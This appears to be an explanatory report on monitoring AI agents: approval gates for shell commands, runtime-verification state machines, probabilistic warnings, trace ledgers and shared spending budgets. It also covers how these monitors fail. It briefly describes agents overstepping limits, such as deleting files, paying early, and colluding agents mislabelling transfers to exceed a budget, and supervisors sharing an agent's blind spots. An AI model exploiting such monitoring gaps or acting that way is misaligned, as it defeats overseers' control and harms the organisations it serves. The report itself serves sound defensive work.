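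This extends the argument by Li and colleagues about two runs with identical records. Identical records are harmless if the same action suits both runs, and the theorem identifies the cases in which no single action suits both.

Heng also proves that discussion among agents does not help if none of them makes a new observation. If the supervisor asks the agent whether stock is really low, the agent can only consult the same record. Choosing at random does not solve the problem either. If k worlds look alike and no action is valid in more than one of them, a policy's chance of acting correctly is at most 1/k in the worst case. The policy behaves the same way in all k worlds, so its chances of success across them add up to at most 1. For the stock record, k is 2 and the limit is one half.

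This limit concerns only the worst case. If the record is wrong on three days in a hundred, an agent that always trusts it is right on the other 97. The theorem also depends on which actions the office allows. If the agent may ask someone to count the shelf first, and a short delay does no harm, then counting is valid in both worlds and the result shows which one the agent is in. A supervisor without the deciding fact can still act correctly if something prompts it to ask. A rule such as "count first if the last count is more than a week old" would prompt it in many cases.

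Heng tested the limit on language models in Study I. Each of the 40 tasks gives the model a log of 60 events in which three teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to a shared setting, and the model has to name the current version. The last event is visible in one form of the task and hidden in the other. When it is hidden, three answers fit the log equally well, so a guess is right a third of the time.

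| Arrangement | Correct with event visible | Correct with event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One model, low / medium / high reasoning effort | 40 / 40 / 40 of 40 | 12 / 17 / 14 of 40 |
| Planner and verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| Tool that cannot reveal the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Tool that can read any event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
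| One sentence stating the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The vote has one task fewer because of a technical error. Without the missing fact, no result was significantly better than guessing. A companion study found the same pattern in 80 new tasks with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Both solved all 80 when a sentence stated the answer. Without that sentence, Opus got 13 to 21 right and Haiku 0 to 6, while guessing would give about 27. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku named the version from before the hidden event. An agent that treats an outdated stock record as current likewise assumes that nothing has changed.

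Heng designed the tasks so that the hidden event could not be recovered from the log, which made near-chance scores almost inevitable. A single fact brought the score back to 40, which is the more informative result. The study does not show how often supervisors in real companies lack the fact they need. A verifier can be useful when the information is available. In Heng's reanalysis of runs from a benchmark for agent teams, removing the planner or the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 points.

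In Study I, the model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when the event was hidden. This is encouraging, because a company could send low-confidence verdicts to a person. However, the model could probably detect that an entry was missing from the log, and an outdated stock record has no such visible gap.

### Showing the supervisor what an action does

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied missing facts in a more practical setting, the approval of shell commands. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to remove old build files, and the agent proposes the command "make clean && make". Depending on a file in the project, this command deletes either just the old build files or the source code as well. A supervisor that reads only the command cannot tell these cases apart.

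The researchers created 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, in which a tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but harmless code in the tool. Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated container, records what happens and gives the supervisor model a short report. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

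| What the supervisor model received | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

More dialogue made the supervisor more cautious but no better at telling the twins apart. Asking a model to predict the command's effects prevented even more harm, but the supervisor still blocked most of the safe twins. Only the observed effects reduced both harm and false blocks. Observed effects help only if the supervisor can interpret them. In a further test with a weaker supervisor model, they cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

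The best result came when the supervisor saw the command and its observed effects but no dialogue. This may be specific to the benchmark, in which the harm is always damage to a file. The supervisor also needs to see the request when the same deletion can be right for one request and wrong for another. On SABER, a broader benchmark that includes ordinary agent mistakes as well as planted instructions, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 19.7% without any approval step. With five systems that judged only text, the rate ranged from 14.8% to 18.8%.

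Caper works because a container can return to its earlier state. Wu and colleagues note that Caper cannot undo effects outside the container. An order to a supplier is such an effect, so the purchasing office can't place one as a trial. Its supervisor has to obtain the deciding fact another way, for instance by asking the warehouse for a list of deliveries that nobody has entered yet.

Anthropic has made similar additions to auto mode. The classifier now receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it receives the destination's status, public or private, before code leaves the machine. Anthropic reports that changes of this kind, along with some new rules, reduced the classifier's miss rate on a set of simulated attacks from 12% to 7%.

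### When the supervisor shares the agent's mistake

A supervisor can have every relevant fact and still misread it in the same way as the agent. Let E be the event that the agent makes an error and M the event that the supervisor misses it. The share of actions with an undetected error is

P(E and M) = P(E) × P(M | E).

The important factor is P(M | E), the chance that the supervisor misses an error this agent has made. Suppose the agent gets 2% of its orders wrong. If the supervisor misses 10% of these errors, 2 in every 1,000 orders are wrong and undetected. If it misses 60%, the figure is 12 in every 1,000. A supervisor that misses only 10% of the errors in a general test could still miss 60% of this agent's errors, because the errors in the test did not come from this agent.

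Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a manager agent with this weakness. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. Claudius gave too many discounts, so in the second phase they added a manager agent called Seymour Cash. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have become profitable despite its manager.

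In another case, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and the manager were both ready to go ahead with 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, until a second employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic says the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which it considers unsurprising because both ran on the same model.

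The example is only suggestive, because some of the approved requests may have deserved approval and Anthropic did not try a manager based on a different model. Anthropic also gave Claudius newer models and better tools during the same phase. One of the changes that helped most was a fixed procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers gives a rough estimate of how much two reviewers' errors overlap. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands (11.0%). It missed 110 of the 910 that the testers approved (12.1%) and 6 of the 143 that they blocked (4.2%), so it was almost three times as likely to miss a command if the human reviewer had also missed it. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 100 commands instead of 110. The difference is small because the testers missed 86% of the commands,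 which left little room for a larger one. A model supervising a copy of itself may share far more errors with it than a model shares with a person. Haiku's answers in the companion to Study I suggest this, since a second copy would probably have made the same assumption about the hidden event.

Shared errors also limit what additional supervisors can do. Suppose the supervisor always repeats a share s of the agent's errors and misses 10% of the rest. Then

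P(M | E) = s + (1 − s) × 0.10.

A miss rate of 60% corresponds to s = 5/9. Adding a second supervisor that has the same blind spots but is otherwise independent lowers the miss rate only to 56%. Errors outside those blind spots get past both supervisors just 1% of the time, but errors inside them still go undetected. The office is left with about 11 undetected errors in every 1,000 orders, down from 12.

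### Another model, other evidence, other documents

A supervisor from a different model family might lower s, but the office should measure the effect before relying on it, since models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text. A useful test would give each candidate supervisor errors that the agent has really made. Synthetic errors are a poor substitute. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the synthetic cases and 17% of the real ones, although the two sets also differ in the kind of danger they contain.

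Using a different model as the supervisor does not supply facts that the supervisor lacks. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the supervisor was an OpenAI model and the agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer. When the supervisor was not given the observed effects, it still blocked most of the safe twins.

Independent evidence addresses both problems. If the supervisor gets a list of recent deliveries directly from the warehouse, it can catch an order based on an outdated record, even if it runs on the same model as the agent. The evidence must not pass through the agent, because the agent's summary can repeat its mistake.

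Accounting departments have long used a version of this idea that needs no language model. Before paying for goods, they compare the office's purchase order, the warehouse's delivery note confirming what arrived, and the supplier's invoice. If the office ordered 400 boxes, the warehouse received 380 and the supplier billed for 400, a gate can hold the payment. The comparison also stops payment for goods that have not arrived. But if an agent fills in the delivery note by copying the invoice, the two documents will always agree.

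Matching the documents cannot show that the office needed the bolts. If the agent relied on the outdated stock record, the order, the delivery note and the invoice will all correctly list 400 boxes, and the payment will go through. To prevent that purchase, someone has to count the boxes on the shelf before the agent places the order.

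## Monitors that follow the order of actions

A gate can stop an early payment by comparing the purchase order, delivery note and invoice, because the delivery note is a record it can look up. Many rules about the sequence of actions involve no such record. To enforce a rule such as the airline's requirement that an agent read a booking before changing it, a monitor has to track what the agent has already done.

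*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives further examples from company workflows, where referral thresholds, authority limits and review requirements all apply to a whole trace. It distinguishes four types of violation that checks on single steps miss. One of these, the cumulative sum violation, covers cases like the office's monthly limit.

### Turning a rule into a state machine

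Runtime verification means checking a program's events against a formal rule while the program runs. A common method turns the rule into a finite state machine, which has a fixed set of states, a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for every event. For the rule "no payment before the goods are received", the machine starts in Waiting:

| Current state | Goods received | Pay | Any other event |
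|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Received | Violation | Waiting |
| Received | Received | Received | Received |

The monitor looks up each proposed call in the table and blocks it if the next state would be Violation. Here are a good and a bad trace:

```
good:  place order      Waiting  → Waiting     allow
       goods received   Waiting  → Received    record
       pay              Received → Received    allow

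bad:   place order      Waiting  → Waiting     allow
       pay              Waiting  → Violation   block
```

The two payment calls can be identical, but the machine is in a different state when the agent makes each one. The state is a one-word summary of everything in the past that matters to this rule. After blocking a payment, the monitor puts the machine back in Waiting because the payment never happened. The agent can then pay once the goods arrive.

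The office needs a separate copy of the machine for each order. With a single copy, the first delivery of the day would unlock every payment. In temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences, the full rule is

□ ∀x ( pay(x) → ⧫ received(x) ).

The symbol □ means "at every step" and ⧫ means "now or at some earlier step". The formula therefore requires that whenever the agent pays for an order x, the goods for x have already arrived. The "goods received" event should come from the warehouse system, not the agent.

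### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor that only watches a run and can halt it can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning, called a prefix, after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) apply this result to agents' tool calls in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*.

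Suppose a run breaks the rule, but each of its prefixes could still continue into a run that keeps the rule. The monitor has to let the run go on at every step, since stopping it might cut off a run that would have kept the rule, so it never stops the bad run. If instead every bad run has a prefix that no continuation can repair, the monitor can enforce the rule as long as it can recognise that prefix and hold the call that completes it.

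"No payment before the goods are received" is a safety property, because a later delivery does not undo the violation. The monthly limit is also a safety property, because an agent breaks it at a specific purchase order.

The monitor also has to check the step at which the run goes wrong. Many systems run a check only when the agent proposes to change a record, but policies also govern how an agent gathers evidence, what it tells the user and when it declares the task complete. *PolicyGuide* (2026) shows that an ideal checker ensures the agent follows a procedure if and only if it runs at every point where the agent could first deviate. If the purchasing agent tells an engineer that a part is unavailable without having searched for it, a check on the next order comes too late, even if that order is permissible.

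### Omissions and deadlines

The rule "pay within 30 days of delivery" is a safety property, because nothing the agent does later can repair a missed deadline. Without the deadline, the rule becomes "pay for every delivery", which is not a safety property, because however long a trace continues without a payment, the agent might still pay later.

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) turns such deadlines into a state machine with a countdown. In the office, a delivery would set the countdown to 30. Each day without a payment lowers it by one, and a payment clears it. A day without a payment when the countdown is already at 0 is a violation. As printed, the construction is one step too lenient. The countdown for a delivery on day 0 reaches 0 on day 30, so a payment on day 31 still clears it. Starting the countdown at 29 would fix this. The difference hardly matters in the paper's driving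 tests, where a step lasts a tenth of a second.

An omission produces no tool call, so the monitor has nothing to block and needs a clock signal to detect that a deadline has passed. If a rule requires a certain call immediately after a trigger, ContrAgent, a system built by Xiao and colleagues, tells the agent which call to make and rejects any other. If the rule sets no deadline, ContrAgent treats the end of the session as the deadline. It then lists the unfinished duties, asks the agent to perform them, and records a failure for any that remain.

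### Contracts for customer-service agents

ContrAgent writes each rule as a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption covers what the agent's surroundings must supply, such as valid authorisation data, and the guarantee covers what the agent must then do. Knowing which part failed helps an operator tell whether a problem came from the surroundings or the agent.

In one example, the guarantee requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call before it runs. To keep the number of states finite, ordinary software tracks any counts the rules need and passes the state machine only the results of comparisons, such as whether the agent has made at most two transfers. A language model helps draft the contracts from policy documents, and people review them before use, but the checking itself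 uses no language model.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven domains, including banking, hotels and libraries. The procedures permit the customer's goal in some tasks and forbid it in others. The agent ran on Google's gemini-2.5-flash model.

| Arrangement | Success on permitted tasks | Correct blocking on forbidden tasks | Median extra time per task |
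|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Putting the procedure in the prompt worked less well as the procedures grew. In tasks with ten or more constraints, the agent with the procedure in its prompt succeeded on 18% of the permitted tasks, while the agent under ContrAgent succeeded on all of them. With a weaker agent model, the rate of correct blocking fell to 45% with the prompt and stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. However, success on permitted tasks under ContrAgent fell to 68%.

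These results probably overstate how well state machines work. SOPBench supplies its procedures as trees of conditions, which ContrAgent could compile directly, whereas an office's procedures are usually a few pages of prose. The language-model judge was also a weak baseline. It stopped three-quarters of the permitted work, while the classifier in Claude Code blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls.

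A second test shows why an office should decide which of its rules matter before it counts violations. Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 recorded traces from τ²-bench, the benchmark that includes the airline tasks. They counted a task as reliable only if all four attempts reached the right final database without breaking a contract. Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, reached the right database in all four attempts in 25–60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but met the stricter standard in none. Most of this drop came from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Of the otherwise successful traces, 97–99% broke it. Without this rule, 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains counted as reliable.

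### Approvals and times missing from recorded traces

A state machine is useful only if the trace contains the events named in its rule. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using recorded traces from AgentDojo and STAC, two security benchmarks in which harmful runs can consist of ordinary-looking calls. They fed the traces to MonPoly, an existing program that checks event logs against temporal rules, without running any agents.

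Each of their five rules requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data outside, or changing a device or its settings.

| Recorded traces | Traces flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

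Three other monitors, one with a formally verified algorithm, flagged the same number of STAC chains. This agreement confirms that the software applied the rules correctly, but not that the verdicts depended on earlier actions. None of the AgentDojo traces contains an approval, so the condition "an earlier approval" always fails and the monitor flags every risky action, regardless of what preceded it. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

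An AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so a better log format would not have recovered the approvals. In 1,980 traces from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, users wrote an average of seven messages, and 52.5% of the traces contained explicit permission before a change to the records. If the purchasing office lets an agent run overnight with nobody available to answer, the agent's log will also contain no approvals, and a rule that requires them will block every payment.

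None of the benchmarks recorded real times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own short logs to test rules with time limits. One rule allows an agent to send data only if consent is less than 24 hours old. MonPoly allowed a transfer 12 hours after consent and flagged the same transfer after 48 hours. This shows that the notation can express such rules, but not how accurate they would be in a company, because the logs were invented.

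Software has to translate tool names into events before any rule can apply, and this step also produces errors. The study's first keyword list treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. Because "Slack" contains the same letters, the software wrongly classified tools for the Slack messaging service as approvals.

### Estimating the chance of a coming violation

Blocking the last call is enough to prevent an early payment, but not a violation that the agent must act well in advance to avoid. Wang and colleagues give the example of a household agent that may not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. After nine minutes away, it has broken no rule, but it may be too far away to return in time. The same problem arises with payment deadlines.

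ProbGuard is a monitor that estimates the chance that a run will stay safe. It describes each state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often each state led to another in past traces. It uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current state. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible transition so that those missing from the traces do not get a probability of zero.

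Suppose an invoice has arrived in the purchasing office but the goods have not. In past traces, the goods arrived at the next step in 12% of such cases, the agent paid too early in 3%, and nothing relevant changed in the other 85%. If p is the chance that the agent never pays too early, then

p = 0.12 + 0.85p, so p = 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.8.

With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would warn the agent now, although no violation has occurred. ProbGuard can add the rule, the current situation and the evidence for the risk to the agent's prompt, or it can halt the run.

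In tests with household agents on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, while task completion fell to 80% of its original level. The strictest halting setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered task completion further. ProbGuard also gave a warning before the violation in all seven driving scenarios. However, the driving software was not a language model, and Wang and colleagues used only 30 traces per scenario, far fewer than needed for a formal guarantee of accuracy.

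The estimates also depend on which facts the designers include. An agent may be more likely to pay early after a supplier sends a reminder. If the chain does not record reminders, it assigns the same probability to early payment with or without one. The counts come from traces collected before deployment, so they may no longer fit after the office changes the agent's model or prompt.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

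A language model can read a whole trace and report anything that looks wrong, without needing a formal rule. *HINTBench* tests how well this works for failures that involve no attacker. Models read completed traces averaging 24 steps, decide whether each run was risky, then identify the risky steps and the type of failure. The scores are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of reported items that are correct with the share of real items found.

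| Task | Human evaluators | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the run was risky | 91.0 | 80.3 |
| Find the risky steps | 89.6 | 59.4 |
| Find them and name one of five types of failure | 81.6 | 45.9 |
| Find them and name one of twelve subtypes | 73.2 | 36.7 |

The last row shows the benchmark's fine-grained Strict-F1. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, and it scored slightly higher (37.9) without extended reasoning. An answer counts as correct if it falls within three steps of the labelled step, which is a wide margin in a trace of 24 steps. The models came out before mid-2026, so newer ones may score higher.

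A harmful call often results from an earlier mistake, which the supervisor has to identify to correct the run. Suppose an agent reads an outdated stock record at step 3 and places an unnecessary order at step 20. If the supervisor rejects only the order, the wrong stock figure stays in the agent's context, and the agent may try another supplier.

Models also did worse when they saw only part of a trace, as a monitor does while an agent is running. The researchers cut each risky trace just after its first risky action and mixed these with the beginnings of safe traces. The best score for distinguishing the two was 64.4, and most general-purpose models tended to call traces safe. Part of the drop may come from the different mix of cases, since half of the shortened traces were safe, compared with a quarter of the full ones.

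### Writing a record once and checking it against many rules

An office may also want to check old traces against a new rule. If it realizes in October that agents should have contacted only people named in the request, it may want to know how often they have contacted anyone else since January. Rereading every trace takes a lot of work, and the office has to repeat it for each new rule.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that needs less computation. One language model reads each trace once and writes a ledger, a short factual account of the agent's actions and their results. This model is not given the rules in advance and is instructed not to judge the actions. A second model then checks each new rule against the ledger, without seeing the original trace.

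For long traces from one benchmark, writing a ledger costs about 32,000 tokens, each check of the ledger costs 2,100, and each check of the full trace costs 30,100. The ledger becomes cheaper once the number of checks exceeds

32,000 / (30,100 − 2,100) ≈ 1.14,

that is, from the second check. Eight checks cost 45,000–50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without one. These figures assume that the rules arrive one at a time. If the office can check them all in a single pass, the saving may disappear.

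Nagarajan and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the reader scores a trace that breaks the rule as more suspicious than one that keeps it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They used eight sets of rules and 900 traces. The same small model read both the full traces and the narrative ledgers, which were written as continuous prose. It did significantly better with the ledgers on four sets, with no significant difference on the other four. For rules that combine several facts, the ledger reader scored 0.777 on the longest traces, compared with 0.713 for a larger model that read them in full.

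Much of this advantage seems to come from gathering the relevant actions in one place. When the researchers made the model with the full trace list those actions first, they found no significant difference between its results and the ledger's.

The form of the ledger also matters. A version with fixed headings reduced ten purchases to one line and lost the amount that a spending rule needed. On rules that involved counting orders and adding up amounts, even narrative ledgers were less accurate than the larger model reading full traces. An ordinary running total works better for the office's monthly limit.

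### Unwritten rules, missing sources and long traces

A state machine applies its rule literally. If a supplier of custom parts asks for a deposit before delivery, the state machine that checks for early payments will block the deposit, although an experienced buyer would know that such deposits are normal. The office then has to write the exception into the rule. If a rule is missing, the monitor allows something it should have stopped.

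ContrAgent's contracts had such gaps even though SOPBench supplied the procedures. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe traces from 23 models, the contracts caught about 75%. Correcting the most influential event in the traces raised that share by only 0.3 percentage points, so misread events explain very few of the misses. The researchers attribute the rest to requirements the contracts did not cover. The 98% from the live test therefore looks like a favourable result.

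Lotfi and colleagues, in *Securing Agentic AI*, describe a hospital agent that speeds up several patient discharges. Each decision has a good reason, but together they violate an observation period in the care guidelines. A monitor will miss this if its hand-written rules omit the period, or if it learned from past traces in which the problem never occurred. In other cases the rule exists, but the model can't see the fact needed to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the examples of whether a document is restricted and whether a recipient is inactive, which may appear only in the company's own records.

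A trace can also contain the right value without showing where it came from. Suppose an agent reads an email, looks up past transactions and pays a supplier. The account number might come from an earlier payment or from a typing error in the email, and the payment call looks the same in both cases. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flags only payments to accounts that do not appear in earlier account data. Flagging every unapproved payment caused false alarms in 11 of 25 harmless runs and detected 79.2% of successful attacks. The narrower rule caused false alarms in 6 of the 25 runs and detected 70.0% of successful attacks. Across 700 harmless runs with various models, it removed 75 false alarms and added none.

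The rule is reliable only if the monitor accepts account numbers solely from the results of lookups the agent actually made, since other text in a trace can resemble an account record. Kekatos and colleagues propose that every log entry have twelve fields, including the time, the source of the data, an approval number, and the state before and after the call. The software that runs the agent already has this information when it makes the call, so recording it takes little extra work. The first payment to a genuine new supplier would still raise an alarm, and the office would need someone to confirm the account.

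Long traces are a problem mainly for monitors that use language models. A state machine stores only its current state, so checking the thousandth step takes no more computation than checking the first. Companies are now adding monitors for long runs of their most capable models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it in limited form. One was trajectory-level monitoring, which follows the sequence of actions in a run as well as the individual actions. The decision suggests that OpenAI considered its existing checks insufficient, but it does not show how well the new monitor works.

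Ledgers shorten a long trace, but they can leave out what a later check needs. When agents operated a computer, much of the evidence was in long files and command outputs, and narrative ledgers scored 0.770, compared with 0.896 for full traces. Narrative ledgers also did worse on rules about the content of messages, and on telephone-support tasks they often failed to record whether the agent or the customer had taken an action. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original traces, because later checks can't use a fact that the ledger left out.

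## Budgets that several actions or agents draw on

A running total is enough to enforce the purchasing office's monthly limit if a single agent places one order at a time. With several agents, the total also has to include orders still in progress, and the software needs a rule for when two agents request the last of the money at the same time.

### Why a cap on each order does not cap the total

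Suppose n agents may each spend at most c per order, and each places k orders a month. Together they can spend up to

n × k × c.

At $5,000 per order, ten agents reach the office's $50,000 limit with one order each. Lowering the per-order cap is even less practical than with a single agent, because the office would have to lower it again every time it added an agent.

Heng gives a minimal example. Two agents share an unspent budget of 10. Each wants to spend 6, checks that 6 is less than 10, and goes ahead, so together they spend 12. Both checks were correct, and more careful checking would not have helped, because neither check included the other agent's spending.

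### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

Mohammadi simulated the fifty purchasing agents that all buy when a supplier's price jumps. Each agent has a limit of $50,000 per purchase and a limit on how often it may buy. The company tolerates a total exposure of $250,000, where exposure is the purchase cost it cannot recover through refunds or cancellations.

A run lasts 1,000 time steps. In normal conditions, the fifty agents together propose about 25 purchases per run. For 50 steps after the price alert, each agent is a hundred times more likely to buy, which adds about 125 purchases. The median purchase is about $15,000, and the company recovers 75% of the cost on average.

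| Control | Exposure as a multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Separate checks, 50 agents | 2.4 |
| Separate checks, 200 agents | 9.7 |
| Separate checks, 1,000 agents | 48 |
| Shared ledger, any number of agents | about 0.48 |
| Circuit breaker that observes exposure at once | 1.03 |
| Circuit breaker with a delay of 50 steps | 2.2 |

With separate checks, fifty agents exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, although every purchase was within its own limits. They never exceeded it with a shared ledger.

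The increase with the number of agents is almost entirely arithmetic, because twenty times as many agents produce twenty times the exposure while the tolerance stays at $250,000. A company with a thousand purchasing agents would probably tolerate more than a company with fifty, so the figure of 48 is a poor guide to real companies. The simulation is more useful for comparing different controls under the same demand.

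The ledger charges each purchase 52% of its price, because in 95% of cases the company loses no more than that. A $15,000 purchase uses $7,800 of the budget, although the average loss is only $3,750. The budget runs out after about $480,000 of purchases, on which the company loses about $120,000 on average, or 48% of the tolerance. The unused remainder protects the company in runs where it recovers less than usual.

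The ledger also blocked most of the purchases that the alert triggered. It allowed all routine purchases before the alert but only 14% of those proposed during the burst. After the burst, the budget was empty, so routine purchases had to wait for the next period. When Mohammadi added an authority that could approve up to 50 extra purchases per period, activity after the burst recovered to 93%. This added $75,000 of exposure, which the ledger recorded as approved. Doubling the budget instead allowed more of the burst's purchases but led to overspending in up to 33% of runs.

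A circuit breaker stops all the agents once the observed exposure reaches the tolerance. Even with instant observation, exposure ended slightly above the tolerance, because the breaker reacts only to purchases that have already gone through. With a delay of 50 steps, which is as long as the burst, the breaker acted after most of the damage was done.

On these figures alone, a breaker with instant observation looks attractive because it overshoots by just 3% and allows roughly twice as much buying as the ledger. But a company often learns only weeks later how much of a purchase it can recover. Until then, its breaker would have to rely on estimates, as the ledger does.

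### Reserving money before an order goes out

Mohammadi's ledger handles each purchase in up to three steps:

1. **Reserve.** Before the order goes out, the ledger checks that committed spending, existing reservations and the new charge fit within the budget together. If they do, it reserves the new charge.
2. **Confirm.** When the order commits, the ledger moves the charge from reserved to committed.
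3. **Cancel.** If the order does not go ahead, the ledger releases the reservation.

Suppose the office has committed $43,200 of this month's $50,000 budget, and agents A and B each try to place a $4,800 order. For simplicity, the ledger charges the full price of each order.

| Event | Committed | Reserved | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $43,200 | $0 | $6,800 |
| A asks for $4,800, and the ledger reserves it | $43,200 | $4,800 | $2,000 |
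| B asks for $4,800, and the ledger refuses | $43,200 | $4,800 | $2,000 |
| Either A's order commits | $48,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Or the supplier turns A's order down | $43,200 | $0 | $6,800 |

In the last case, B can ask again and get the money.

If both requests arrive at once, the ledger has to finish checking and reserving the money for one agent before it starts on the other. Otherwise, both agents could read the total of $43,200, calculate that their own order would bring it to $48,000, and go ahead. The office would then have spent $52,800.

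In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced this race with live calls to a language model. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units (thousandths of a cent). Each agent estimated that its call would cost 31 units and checked that this amount was available. All three checked before any had recorded a cost. Each call cost 23 units, so together they spent 69. The agents overspent in all 30 trials without a lock, and in none when a lock let only one agent at a time check and reserve budget. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the failure works but not how often it occurs in practice.

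The lock admitted only one agent, although two calls would have used only 46 of the 60 units, because each agent had to reserve 31. An agent that tried again after the first call had finished would have found 37 units left, enough for another reservation.

Larger organisations can apply the same procedure to several budgets at once. In Mohammadi's design, a purchase counts against the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole company, and the ledger reserves the charge in all three or in none. The extra levels also stop one workflow from using up the shared budget. In a test with one misbehaving workflow, a sub-budget raised the throughput of a neighbouring workflow from 48% to 89%.

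The simulation included no refunds, so it did not test the full cycle. In a separate speed test, reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 microseconds. The ledger in that test ran in one machine's memory, so the figure excludes the time a real ledger needs to save each entry and coordinate with other machines.

### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

The cancel step is risky when an agent sends a payment and gets no reply. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe how this can break a budget even though every calculation seems right:

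1. A coordinator has permission to make two payments. It gives one to worker A and one to worker B.
2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends its payment, but the reply never arrives.
4. After a timeout, the coordinator assumes that A has failed and gives A's unused payment to B.
5. B pays again. Then A's payment, which was only slow, also completes.

The workers have now made three payments when they had permission for two. The coordinator treated a missing reply as proof that the payment had not happened.

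Zhu and Wang address this by keeping a payment charged to the budget while its outcome is uncertain. The ledger releases the money only if the payment system can prove that the payment did not happen and no longer can. If nobody ever finds out whether the payment happened, the money stays charged permanently. Each request also carries a fixed identification key, so the payment system can recognise duplicates.

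Mohammadi's ledger can release old reservations when the budget runs short. By Zhu and Wang's argument, this is safe only for orders that have not been sent. If a supplier's website stops responding after an agent submits a $4,800 order, the office should keep the $4,800 reserved and ask the supplier whether the order went through before buying elsewhere. The disadvantage is that an unresolved order can block money the office needs.

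A similar problem arises when two branches of a company lose contact with each other. Zhu and Wang prove that the branches cannot both safely keep the right to spend the same unallocated money, since neither can tell whether the other has already spent it. Each branch needs its own share in advance. Their results assume that every payment passes through a gateway with reliable records. They tested the method with formal models and simulated crashes, but not in a working company.

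### Wrong prices and losses that come together

A ledger limits the charges, not the losses, so the total can be a poor measure of the risk even when every charge is added correctly. Mohammadi tested what happens when the charges are wrong.

When the ledger charged half the correct amount, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. The ledger then charged each purchase 26% of its price, while the average loss was 25%, so a run with slightly higher losses than average exceeded the tolerance. When the ledger charged four times the correct amount, it let through only 5% of the proposed spending. Overcharging is easier to notice because people complain when their orders do not go through, whereas an undercharging ledger shows all spending as within budget.

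A ledger can also assign a purchase to the wrong category. In one simulation, colluding agents labelled final transfers as refundable, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. An error in a tool's description could have the same effect. Mohammadi's design therefore determines the category from the tool and the request instead of accepting the agent's label. If it cannot identify the category, it charges for the most expensive one that fits.

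Counting the full price of every purchase against the budget would avoid some of these errors but would also block many harmless purchases. On a mix of refundable and final purchases, the ledger with separate categories allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a simple cap on the total price.

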